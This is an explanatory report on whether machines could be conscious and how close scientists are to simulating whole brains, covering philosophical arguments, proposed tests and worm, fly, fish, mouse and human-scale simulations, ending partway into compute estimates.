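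Mogensen takes another approach, which assumes that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure, so that what one part contributes depends on the whole. In a summary of *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, he calls his reliance on this assumption the greatest weakness of his response.

Seth rejects step 1 of the argument. He argues that a silicon chip could never behave exactly like a neuron, because neurons are living cells whose behavior depends on how they keep themselves alive. For example, Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire spikes to clear waste products from their metabolism. Seth argues that engineers would have to invent a silicon metabolism to replace such a neuron perfectly.

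That is a good objection to *perfect* replacement. A chip could calculate when the neuron would have needed to clear its waste, and fire at those moments, but it would also have to exchange the right chemicals with its neighbours, which is much harder. However, a replacement might not need to be perfect, because Chalmers's argument only requires the person's behaviour and judgements to stay the same. Neurons are noisy, so if a chip differed from the original by less than the neuron's normal variation, the difference would have little effect on the rest of the brain.

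The chemical problem also arises only when a chip is put in a living brain. In a simulation of a whole brain, the neighbouring cells and the chemicals would all be numbers in the same computer, so no part would need a real metabolism to interact with the others. Seth's objection could therefore defeat the thought experiment without showing that such a simulation would behave wrongly. But people who think the simulation would be conscious would then lose one of their main arguments.

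Even if the replacement argument works for chips, it might not extend to software. *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (Aru, Larkum and Shine, 2023) describes integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the real causal connections in a physical system. According to that theory, software can't be conscious, because it has no causal power of its own. A brain made of chips wired together like neurons might be conscious, but a program simulating the same brain on an ordinary computer would not be. Chalmers disagrees because he thinks a running program gives the hardware the right pattern of causes and effects.

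### What do recent critics of machine minds deny?

Critics of the comparison between brains and computers agree less than they often seem to. Seth doubts that ordinary computers can be conscious. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, Romain Brette argues that the brain is not a computer. Mazviita Chirimuuta warns in *The Details Might Just Matter* against mistaking models of the brain for the brain itself. Aru, Larkum and Shine ask whether large language models are conscious.

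| | Machine intelligence | Machine consciousness | The brain as a computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seth | Accepts that AI is intelligent in some ways | Thinks it unlikely on digital computers, but possible with other technology | Rejects |
| Brette | Makes no claim | Makes no claim | Rejects as a literal description |
| Chirimuuta | Accepts that machines perform some cognitive tasks | Thinks consciousness may depend on living cells | Accepts as a useful simplification |
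| Aru and colleagues | Do not deny it | Deny it for language models, but leave future software open | Think current computational theories may be too simple |

None of them denies that a machine could be intelligent, so their arguments do little damage to Mauk's claim if "think" means solving problems.

Brette's case depends on what it means to program something. A programmer can set a computer's instructions however they like to achieve a goal, but nobody can do that to a brain. Evolution has no goal, and it doesn't set synapse strengths, because the genome contains no map of them. Plasticity does change synapse strengths, but only according to the brain's own processes, so a cat can't program itself to play chess.

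A network of McCulloch and Pitts's on-off neurons can carry out any logical function if someone chooses the right connections. Brette replies that a disorganised pile of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it correctly, yet nobody calls the pile a computer. The person running a model decides which quantities are fixed settings and which ones change, whereas in a brain the synapse strengths are changing along with everything else.

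This is a strong argument against calling the brain a programmable computer, but a weaker one against the idea that the brain computes, which Brette treats as a separate question. A basic pocket calculator computes even though its owner can't program it. Brette's claim that a person isn't programmable also looks doubtful. Before electronic machines, a "computer" was someone employed to calculate by following instructions, and Turing based his mathematical machine on such a person.

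The argument also doesn't count against simulation. A computer can simulate the weather even though the weather is not a computer, as the biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out in his reply to Searle. Brette's broader complaint is about how scientists explain the brain. In his summary of *The brain, in theory*, he proposes treating the brain as a self-organised, developing community of living cells rather than an assembly of machine parts. If he is right, modellers may need to include development and what happens inside cells, which would make a good simulation harder to build.

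Chirimuuta, a philosopher who trained in vision science, suspects that neuroscientists have often imposed simplicity on the brain through their models. Many of them assume that a simple model works because it has uncovered something simple underneath the brain's messy details. In Brain Inspired's *BI 186 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2024), she calls her position "haptic realism", after the sense of touch. Someone who explores an object by touch learns about the object itself, but what they learn depends on how they handle it. Likewise, neuroscientists can learn real things about the brain from computational models without showing that the brain is a computational system.

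She thinks such models can't explain consciousness in the way they explain object recognition. To explain object recognition, researchers can build a network that recognises objects, find out how it does so, and look for the same features in the brain. They can't do this for consciousness, because current computers aren't conscious and computer science provides no method for making one that is. So she suggests looking at what animals have and computers lack, such as living, metabolising cells.

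She identifies a real gap in the explanation, but that gap is not evidence that a machine lacks consciousness. People are conscious even though no one can explain why. If engineers copied a brain without understanding why the original was conscious, the copy might be conscious for the same unknown reason. It might also lack something that consciousness requires. Chirimuuta argues that modellers are likely to leave out whatever their theory treats as background.

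Seth proposes what that ingredient might be. He starts from the theory that perception is prediction: the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects wrong guesses. The brain predicts the state of the body in the same way, including heart rate and blood oxygen, to keep the body alive. Seth thinks emotions and moods are how these predictions feel, which would explain why they are usually good or bad. Regulation continues down to individual cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. So he suggests that experience may depend on being a living thing that has to keep itself going.

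He admits that he has no conclusive argument for this and that it is a minority view. One piece of evidence he offers is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This gives his view some support, but until the twentieth century everything that could play chess was alive too. Living things were the only complex information processors around, so we can't tell from the pattern whether consciousness depends on life or on the processing.

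Seth also sees a contradiction in the hope of surviving as a detailed simulation. If simple neural networks captured everything important about the brain, a digital copy might be enough. But people who want to simulate every ion channel presumably think simple networks leave something out, which suggests that more than computation is involved. By this argument, the more detail a copy needs, the less reason there is to expect it to be conscious.

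Needing more detail to simulate a brain could mean that the brain's computation is complicated, or that the brain isn't computing at all. An engineer might have to simulate an old calculator transistor by transistor to reproduce all its quirks, but the calculator would still be doing arithmetic.

### Does a simulated brain have what language models lack?

Aru and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the language models of 2023 were conscious. The models took in text, which carries far less information about the world than an animal's senses do. They lacked brain structures that many theories connect with consciousness, especially the dense loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. And they were not alive, so shutting one down did it no harm.

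Many later models accept images and sound as well as text. Aru and colleagues expected this but didn't think it would be enough for consciousness, because senses matter to an organism only if it already has needs and a point of view. A person in a flotation tank receives very little sensory input but remains conscious.

The second reason counts much more against language models than against simulated brains, because a complete brain simulation would include the thalamus and its loops to the cortex. But the level of detail might matter. According to dendritic integration theory, which Aru and Larkum helped to develop, consciousness depends on certain large neurons in the cortex with two compartments, one receiving signals about the outside world and the other receiving signals from within the brain. On this theory, a person is conscious when the two compartments are coupled. In experiments,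 several anaesthetics uncoupled them, although the cells could still fire.

A whole-brain simulation made of point neurons would lack these two compartments, but a more detailed model could include them. On this theory, a simulation could reproduce much of the brain's spiking and still leave out what matters for consciousness.

The third reason applies to any simulation. A cell has to break down real molecules to release energy, and no program can do that. Aru and colleagues suggest that consciousness might be similarly hard to separate from its biological machinery, though they don't claim that it requires this chemistry. If it is that hard to separate, even a simulation with the right compartments and loops would behave like a person without feeling anything.

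### What could a test show?

Seth points out that there is no definitive test for consciousness, because nobody agrees on what consciousness requires. Tests can still show whether a system is intelligent and how closely it resembles a brain.

**Conversation.** In 1950, Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its typed answers from a person's. Passing shows that a machine can converse like a human under the test's conditions, as GPT-4.5 did in five-minute conversations, but not how it does so. Searle and the Churchlands, who disagree about much else, agree that passing isn't enough for a conscious mind.

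Language models are especially hard to judge this way. They learn from text in which conscious people describe what they see and feel, so we should expect them to produce similar descriptions whether or not they feel anything. It would be more interesting if a simulated brain built only from measurements of cells began to talk about the colour red, because training on human conversation could not explain it. The simulation would have reproduced whatever in the brain makes people talk about their experiences, though Seth could still say that it had no experiences of its own.

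Failing the test shows very little about whether something has a mind. Babies and dogs would fail, and so would an intelligent adult who didn't know the language. A simulated brain might also fail because its builders had given it poor inputs.

**Behaving like an animal.** Anthony Zador and colleagues (2023) proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as well as the real animal does. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump between trees. Passing would show flexible control of a body, which conversation doesn't test. Modellers could also start with simple animals and work up to complicated ones, without waiting for a simulation that can talk.

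A simulated mouse brain could fail because of errors in the brain model or in the simulated muscles, whiskers or surroundings. Researchers could check by giving the same body to a different controller. If that controller succeeded, the body probably wasn't the problem.

Passing the test wouldn't settle whether the artificial mouse felt anything. Searle says we attribute minds to animals because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us. An artificial mouse that passed would behave like a real one but be made of different material. How strong the remaining evidence is depends on whether the material matters, which is the point in dispute.

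**Matching behaviour and brain activity.** Aran Nayebi, with Jenelle Feather, Meenakshi Khosla and Apurva Ratan Murty (2025), proposed a "NeuroAI Turing Test", which a model passes if both its behaviour and its internal activity are as similar to an animal's as one animal's are to another's. If researchers can predict 60% of the variation in one mouse's neural responses from another mouse's, a model that also predicts about 60% meets the standard for internal activity, while one that predicts 30% falls short.

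This test suits brain simulation best of the four, because an emulation is supposed to reproduce the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. A pass would be good evidence that the model works like the brain, at least for the regions and tasks the researchers measured. The evidence would be much stronger if they also intervened in both, for instance by silencing the same group of cells in the animal and the model, and the two still matched.

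If the model passed tests of behaviour but failed tests of internal activity, it would be a poor copy of the brain. It could still be intelligent, since there may be many ways to solve the same problem. Chess programs, for example, can win games even though they work nothing like a grandmaster's brain.

Surgeons could replace a small part of a person's brain with a device and see what changed. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a version of this as a test for whether a material can support consciousness. If the person could still see, remember and move normally, the device would be doing the replaced part's job. The rat experiments with artificial cerebellar circuits were a very limited example of such a replacement.

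Cochlear implants show why the location of an artificial part matters. They bypass damaged cells in the inner ear and stimulate the hearing nerve directly, and many deaf people who have them report hearing sounds. But the implant only supplies input to a living brain, so Seth could accept that these people hear without accepting that electronics can be conscious. A more informative test would be to replace part of the cortex that is important in theories of consciousness.

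If the patient then said that colours had faded, this might mean that silicon can't support colour experience, or that the device had sent the wrong signals, or that the operation had damaged nearby tissue. Researchers would have to rule out the last two first, and the patient's report would itself be good evidence that the device was not an exact functional copy.

If the patient noticed nothing, the result would also be hard to interpret, because a device that sends exactly the same signals as the original tissue will make the patient say the same things whether or not the device contributes any experience. A more accurate replacement therefore makes the patient's report weaker evidence about consciousness.

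## How close are scientists to simulating a whole brain?

Nobody has a simulated human brain that could take any of these tests. The fruit fly is the best case so far. A model of nearly all the neurons in its brain, with wiring taken from a real fly, correctly predicts a good deal about how flies feed and groom. Some simulations have as many neurons as a human brain, but their builders had to generate most of the wiring.

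| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Neurons in a leading simulation | Where the simulation's wiring comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All | 136 | Measured, with strengths fitted |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 3,000 | Measured |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | 127,400 | Measured |
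| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | Almost 10 million | Generated from averages |
| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | One cubic millimetre, about 16,000 neurons | 86 billion | Generated from brain scans |

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. The fly model barely qualifies, at about 91%, while the human-scale model qualifies easily, so the label is a poor guide to how closely a model resembles a brain.

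### How can researchers tell whether a model is right?

The easiest check is to adjust a model until it reproduces recorded activity, but many different settings can usually do this. Suppose a signal passes from neuron A to neuron B to neuron C, and each synapse multiplies it by some strength. If C's response is six times A's activity, the two strengths might be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. Researchers who record only A and C can't determine which pair is correct.

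Modellers can also hold back some of the recordings and test whether the model predicts them. This catches models that have only memorised their data, but a model can pass without working like a brain. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network then predicted how the neurons would respond to new films, although it used no information about how the neurons were connected.

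Experimenters can test causes more directly by silencing or stimulating particular cells. In the example above, they could activate B and see whether C's response was three or six times as large. A model that predicts such results for many cells is probably right about some of the circuit.

The most demanding tests involve behaviour and learning. Testing behaviour usually requires giving the model a simulated body, and the body's own control software may then produce much of the behaviour. A model can learn only if it has rules for changing its synapses, which many large models lack.

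A model can do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the courtship of 459 pairs of flies. In many of the males, they had silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron. The network learned to predict the males' behavior, but when the researchers compared its internal activity with recordings it had not been trained on, from five of those cell types, the correlation was only about 0.35.

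### Why a wiring diagram didn't produce a working worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. In 1986, after about 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells). Forty years later, no simulation does everything the worm does.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. In the version its members described in 2018, signals travelled from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm could not react to its surroundings. OpenWorm also had to estimate the electrical behaviour of many types of ion channel from related channels in other species, because researchers had recorded only a few of the worm's own.

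In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about what the diagram leaves out. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds, they activated one neuron in the worm's head with a laser and watched the rest. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

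They then put the known wiring into a computer model, estimated from gene activity which synapses excite and which inhibit, and used the model to predict the same responses. Pairs of neurons with stronger predicted responses tended to have larger responses in the worm. But the model's predictions of the size of each response were worse than guessing the average for every pair. When the researchers fitted the strength and sign of each connection to the data, the predictions improved but were still poor.

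Part of the explanation is that a neuron can also release signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding tissue to cells it has no synapse with. A neuron called RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would stay quiet. In mutant worms that cannot release these molecules normally, the responses were weaker or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, and some of the signals arrived in less than a second.

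This can't be the whole explanation, because the wiring model also did poorly on the mutants, although somewhat better than on normal worms. The model's assumptions about timing may be wrong. The experiment was also limited because the worms were held still and the engineered strain is much less active than a normal one. But the model doesn't account for all of the mismatch, since many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no response at all.

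The measurements give modellers a much better target than the wiring diagram alone. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in 2025, compares the map from real worms with one made by stimulating simulated neurons one at a time. In the simulation, the neurons for forward movement settle at a higher level of activity than those for reversing, which agrees with an earlier finding that the worm's network favours crawling forwards.

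The most complete worm simulation is probably BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in detail and a body with 96 muscles, and what the body senses feeds back into the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant much as a real one does. Correlations between its neurons' activity also match recordings from real worms, but this is weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the researchers tuned the synapses to produce that match. The zigzagging is one behaviour out of many, and the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons.

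Researchers can also ignore the biology and learn from recordings alone. Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. Reaching 180 steps, about two minutes, would require roughly 30 times as much data, or about 8,400 worms.

### The fruit fly model

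The fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm's whole body, yet its wiring has so far been more useful for prediction. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult female's brain. They used the integrate-and-fire neuron from the start of this report, with a resting voltage of −52 mV, a threshold of −45 mV and a time constant of 20 ms. Each neuron excited or inhibited its partners depending on its neurotransmitter, which software had predicted from the microscope images.

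The researchers took almost every setting from earlier work. They tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which they kept the same throughout the simulated brain. They chose a value at which activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons produces a suitable response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube (proboscis). At that value, one synapse raises a neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 mV, so a resting neuron needs input from about 160 synapses at once to fire.

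A model with only one free parameter can be adjusted very little to fit its data, so its predictions are more convincing than those of a heavily tuned model. Shiu and colleagues also checked whether the wiring mattered by shuffling the connection strengths at random. The sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only one out of 100 with shuffled strengths.

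The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. For each type, the model predicted whether activating it would make MN9 fire, and the researchers then used light to activate the same cells in living flies.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no extension" would have been right 87% of the time, because most types don't make the proboscis extend. But the model also identified ten of the 14 types that do, and it wrongly predicted extension for only one other type.

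Of the model's predictions that the researchers could test, 91% of 164 were correct. Excluding the 106-type screen, the figure was 84%, which is a fairer summary of its accuracy.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Ir94e taste neurons had seemed to attract flies to food with a little salt in it. The model predicted that they would make the fly less likely to extend its proboscis, though not enough to stop it from eating very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both points. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, which the synapse counts alone would not have shown.

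Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model misses cases where one neuron works by quieting another that is normally active. The model also leaves out gap junctions and the drifting molecules that matter so much in the worm. Usnea, a neuron type the model got wrong, seems to depend on such molecules.

The fly and worm models faced different tests, so the 91% doesn't show that we can learn far more from a fly's wiring than from a worm's. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits that run from the senses to a movement. Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be in thousands of pairs of neurons, whether or not anyone expected them to interact. The fly model might do badly on that test too, or it might do better than the worm model, since many of the worm's neurons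 don't produce the all-or-nothing spikes that the fly model assumes.

A second fly model uses training to estimate what the wiring leaves out. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. The fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit across the eye, so they built most of the model by copying the wiring of a small region 721 times. The model has 734 adjustable numbers, including the response speed of each cell type and the strength of each type of connection. They set these by training the network on short film clips until it could detect which way things were moving.

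Lappalainen and colleagues did not specify how any individual neuron in their model should behave, yet after training, its neurons resembled real ones. For example, the cell types known as T4 and T5 responded to movement in particular directions, as they do in flies. The group found that the model agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. That figure doesn't show how many separate predictions were wrong, but it is good evidence that wiring and a known task can together reveal a lot about what each cell does. The model did much worse when the group removed the correct wiring or the correct signs of the synapses.

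The method works only where researchers already know what a circuit is for. Detecting motion is an easy task to specify, but it is much less obvious what task to train a whole-brain model on.

### Did a company upload a fly?

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the body runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. According to Particle.news' *Eon Systems Claims First Full Fruit Fly Brain Emulation*, the virtual fly walks, turns, grooms itself and looks for food without programmed rules or training.

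Most of the parts already existed. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* explains that the brain builds on the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, one of whom had moved to Eon by the time their paper came out. Another research group had developed the body, NeuroMechFly. Eon connected the two, so that what the virtual fly senses activates neurons in the model, and the activity of other neurons moves the body.

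The connectome can't have supplied everything the fly needs to walk. FlyWire covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which has about 33,000 neurons and contains the circuits that coordinate the legs. Something else has to turn a command such as "walk forwards" into leg movements. NeuroMechFly can do this without a brain model, since its first version had learned a stable walking pattern by 2022. The simulated brain may therefore determine when and where the fly walks, while separate software controls how its legs move.

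Human Progress also says that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure appears to come from the 106-type proboscis screen, which has nothing to do with walking.

No independent group appears to have checked Eon's claim, and Particle.news noted the lack of a peer-reviewed paper. Trym Braathen, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, first thought the announcement meant that Eon had fully copied a fly's brain, but no longer thought so after reading the company's explanation (*Trym Braathen's quick takes*).

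Eon could test fairly easily how much the connectome contributes by shuffling the connection strengths, as Shiu and colleagues did, and putting the scrambled brain in the same body. If the fly still walked and groomed convincingly, the behaviour would be mostly due to the body's software. If it walked but no longer found food, the brain model would be responsible for the steering. Until someone does this, the demonstration is best seen as a useful way to connect a brain model to a body. It falls well short of an emulation, if only because the model's synapses never change, so it can't learn as a real fly does.

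### Recording a whole fish brain

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at once. For a dataset called ZAPBench, Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other sights. The microscope imaged the brain about once per second, which is far too slow to detect individual spikes. Still, no comparable recording exists for a mouse or an adult fly.

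The group set aside one of the nine types of visual test so that modellers could train on the other eight and try to predict the ninth. Alexander Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a network directly on the video of the brain. In the unseen test, the network predicted one step ahead better than further into the future. Training it on recordings from two other fish did not help, which suggests either that the method was not good at finding what the fish had in common or that brains this young differ a great deal.

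Researchers are now mapping the wiring of the same fish, which could settle how much a brain's wiring helps predict its activity. The available worm and fly data can't settle this cleanly because they mostly combine wiring from one animal with activity from others. If adding the fish's own connectome greatly improves the predictions, wiring must contain much of the missing information, but if it makes little difference, modellers will need to measure something else.

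A smaller study gives some reason for optimism. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of the brainstem that holds a larva's eyes steady. They turned the map into a very simple model that represents each neuron only by its firing rate. The model correctly predicted how strongly each population of neurons would respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. The circuit does a simple job, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would work for hunting or learning.

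### The mouse: a small real map and a large invented one

The best mammalian data come from a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. In the MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse over six days. They then sliced the same piece of brain and imaged it with electron microscopes. The piece contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses between them.

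The map is still incomplete. Software sometimes joins two different cells or splits one in two, so people have to check the results. By January 2025, they had corrected the axons of about 1,700 neurons, fewer than 2% of those in the volume. The volume is only about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and most of the long-range inputs to its neurons come from outside it, so anyone simulating the cubic millimetre would have to invent much of the input.

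In 2025, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications led a far larger simulation, of the whole mouse cortex. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and it ran on the supercomputer Fugaku (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Its neurons are more detailed than those in the fly model, and each has many compartments (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*).

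To build this cortex, the team used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, GeekWire reports. The connection data come from many mice and show which regions send axons to which others. Researchers can estimate from these data how many synapses should run from one region to another, but a program has to choose which individual neurons those synapses join. Researchers did not measure the wiring synapse by synapse, since nobody has mapped more than a few cubic millimetres of any mouse's brain that way.

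The exact wiring doesn't matter for testing whether a supercomputer can run a network of this size and detail, and the Fugaku run showed that one can. Yamazaki told GEN that the run was a technical feat but only the first step. The University of Electro-Communications also hopes that such a model will show how damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spreads. For that, the generated wiring would have to behave like real wiring, and a model this detailed has many settings that could be wrong. Reproducing a memory or a learned skill is harder still, because it probably depends on which synapses are strong in one particular animal, and that information is lost in averages over many mice.

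An earlier, smaller model from the Allen Institute is a good example of careful testing. Yazan Billeh and colleagues (2020) simulated about 230,000 neurons of the mouse's visual cortex, 52,000 of them in detail, and compared the results with recordings from mice looking at moving stripes. They used the model to predict several rules about how the cells should be connected, and independent experiments later supported some of them. Atle Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) then compared the model with measurements of the currents flowing in and out of cells at different depths in the cortex. It didn't match until they changed some connection strengths and added feedback from other areas. The original model had reproduced the neurons' firing rates quite well with the wrong pattern of inputs, as the example with A, B and C would suggest.

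### What happened to the ten-year promise?

In July 2009, Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that his team could do it within ten years. He had started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland four years earlier. In 2013, the European Union began funding the much larger Human Brain Project, which Markram had proposed and helped to lead.

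In 2015, a year after the halfway point of its schedule, Blue Brain published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Its largest recent model, from 2024, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons, and the model covers only part of a young rat's cortex. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

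Blue Brain's simulation also fell short in its wiring. The project began before large connectomes were available, so its software placed copies of known cell shapes in a virtual piece of cortex and put synapses where the cells' branches came close together. It then removed most of these synapses until the totals matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has criticised this approach for producing a brain whose connections are only statistically realistic.

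Tests of the 2024 model gave mixed evidence of its accuracy. Its spontaneous activity was similar to a living animal's, and the team recreated five laboratory experiments, including one in which researchers had switched off selected cells with light. But the team had used two of the five to calibrate the model, so only three were independent tests. Some of the comparisons also used data from other parts of the cortex. For example, the team tested the model with simulated whisker movements, although the region it represents doesn't process signals from the whiskers.

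The Human Brain Project ran until 2023 and cost about €600 million. It moved away from Markram's goal early on. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its narrow focus and its management, and in 2015 its board dissolved the three-person committee, including Markram, that had run it. The project later produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software that researchers still use. It never produced a simulated human brain that thinks, or one based on measured wiring.

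Markram's forecast was badly wrong. Computers have improved enough to run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but he underestimated how long it would take to find out what those networks should contain.

### Simulations with 86 billion neurons

In 2024, Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported simulating a network of up to 86 billion simple spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. In late 2025, researchers at Jülich in Germany announced plans to use the supercomputer JUPITER for a network of 20 billion neurons, roughly the number in the human cerebral cortex.

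None of these networks can use measured wiring, because almost none is available. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to map its wiring is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Software identified about 16,000 neurons in it, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

Lu and colleagues instead used scans of living people, which show how strongly regions are connected. But a typical cube in such a scan is 2 mm on each side and would hold more than 100,000 neurons at the density of that mapped piece. A program has to fill in all the detail below that scale.

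The simulated brain's slow fluctuations at rest closely matched a real person's scan. But the group had adjusted the model using scan data, so the match is mostly a result of that adjustment. The test is also coarse, because a signal averaged over 100,000 neurons would look much the same under many different wirings. The result shows that today's hardware can run a network the size of a human brain, but it provides hardly any evidence that the network does what a human brain does.

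### What is still missing?

Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain simulations on ten features, such as the accuracy of their wiring, the variety of their cells and whether their synapses can change. Some features were missing from every simulation, partly because the field is short of money and people. The researchers estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

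They also see recording brain activity as harder to scale up than mapping the brain's wiring. Scientists can take as long as they like to map dead tissue, so larger connectomes mainly require more work and money. Recording has to happen in a living animal, where tissue scatters light and probes do damage. No one has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The most anyone has recorded is about 80% of the neurons in a zebrafish larva's brain and half of those in the worm's nervous system. In mice, the most is about a million neurons, or a little over 1%, measured twice a second.

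Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain won't be feasible for the foreseeable future. They plan to study small animals whose wiring, chemistry and activity scientists can all measure, learn rules for inferring what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, and then apply those rules to larger brains. This is sensible, but it works only if the rules also hold there. The worm is the easiest animal to measure, but it is probably the worst guide to a mammal because its neurons rely so much on graded voltages and drifting molecules. The zebrafish and the fly are better guides, and scientists could use the MICrONS mouse to check the rules against a piece of mammalian cortex.

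The rules also need to come from experiments that change the brain's activity. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Dean Pospisil and colleagues propose measuring how strongly each neuron in the fly affects every other neuron. The fly's 140,000 neurons make almost 20 billion pairs to test. But only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so if neurons that don't share one have little direct effect on each other, testing about two million pairs would be enough. That assumption may not hold, since in the worm results the neuron RID strongly affected cells it barely connects to.

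Learning is the largest gap. A fly that receives an electric shock while smelling an odour will afterwards avoid that odour, and neuroscientists know a lot about the cells involved. A good test of a whole-brain model would be whether it learns to avoid the odour after the same pairing, as quickly as a fly does and without confusing that odour with others. The 2024 fly model can't learn this because its synapses have fixed strengths. Mauk's model of the cerebellum does learn, but it covers one small circuit whose learning rule researchers had studied for decades. A whole-brain model would need learning rules for many kinds of synapse, and no connectome contains them.

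## How much data and computing power would a human brain take?

Even if neuroscientists knew every rule that the parts of a human brain follow, they would still need a computer fast enough to apply those rules. To copy a particular person, they would also need a scan of that person's brain. Estimates of the computing power required range from less than one current AI chip provides to far more than all the world's computers combined. The estimates differ mostly because researchers disagree about how much detail a simulation must include.

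Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

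### An estimate in three steps

Carlsmith's main estimate counts the spikes that arrive at synapses:

1. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
3. If each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP to process, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The synapse count and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, but the computation per spike is uncertain by a factor of 100, so it matters most. At 1 FLOP per spike, the program just adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. At 100 FLOP, it can also track how the synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 ms. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that this tracking takes 40 FLOP. The rest is a margin for anything Carlsmith missed.

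Several earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith bases his much lower rate mainly on the brain's energy supply. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

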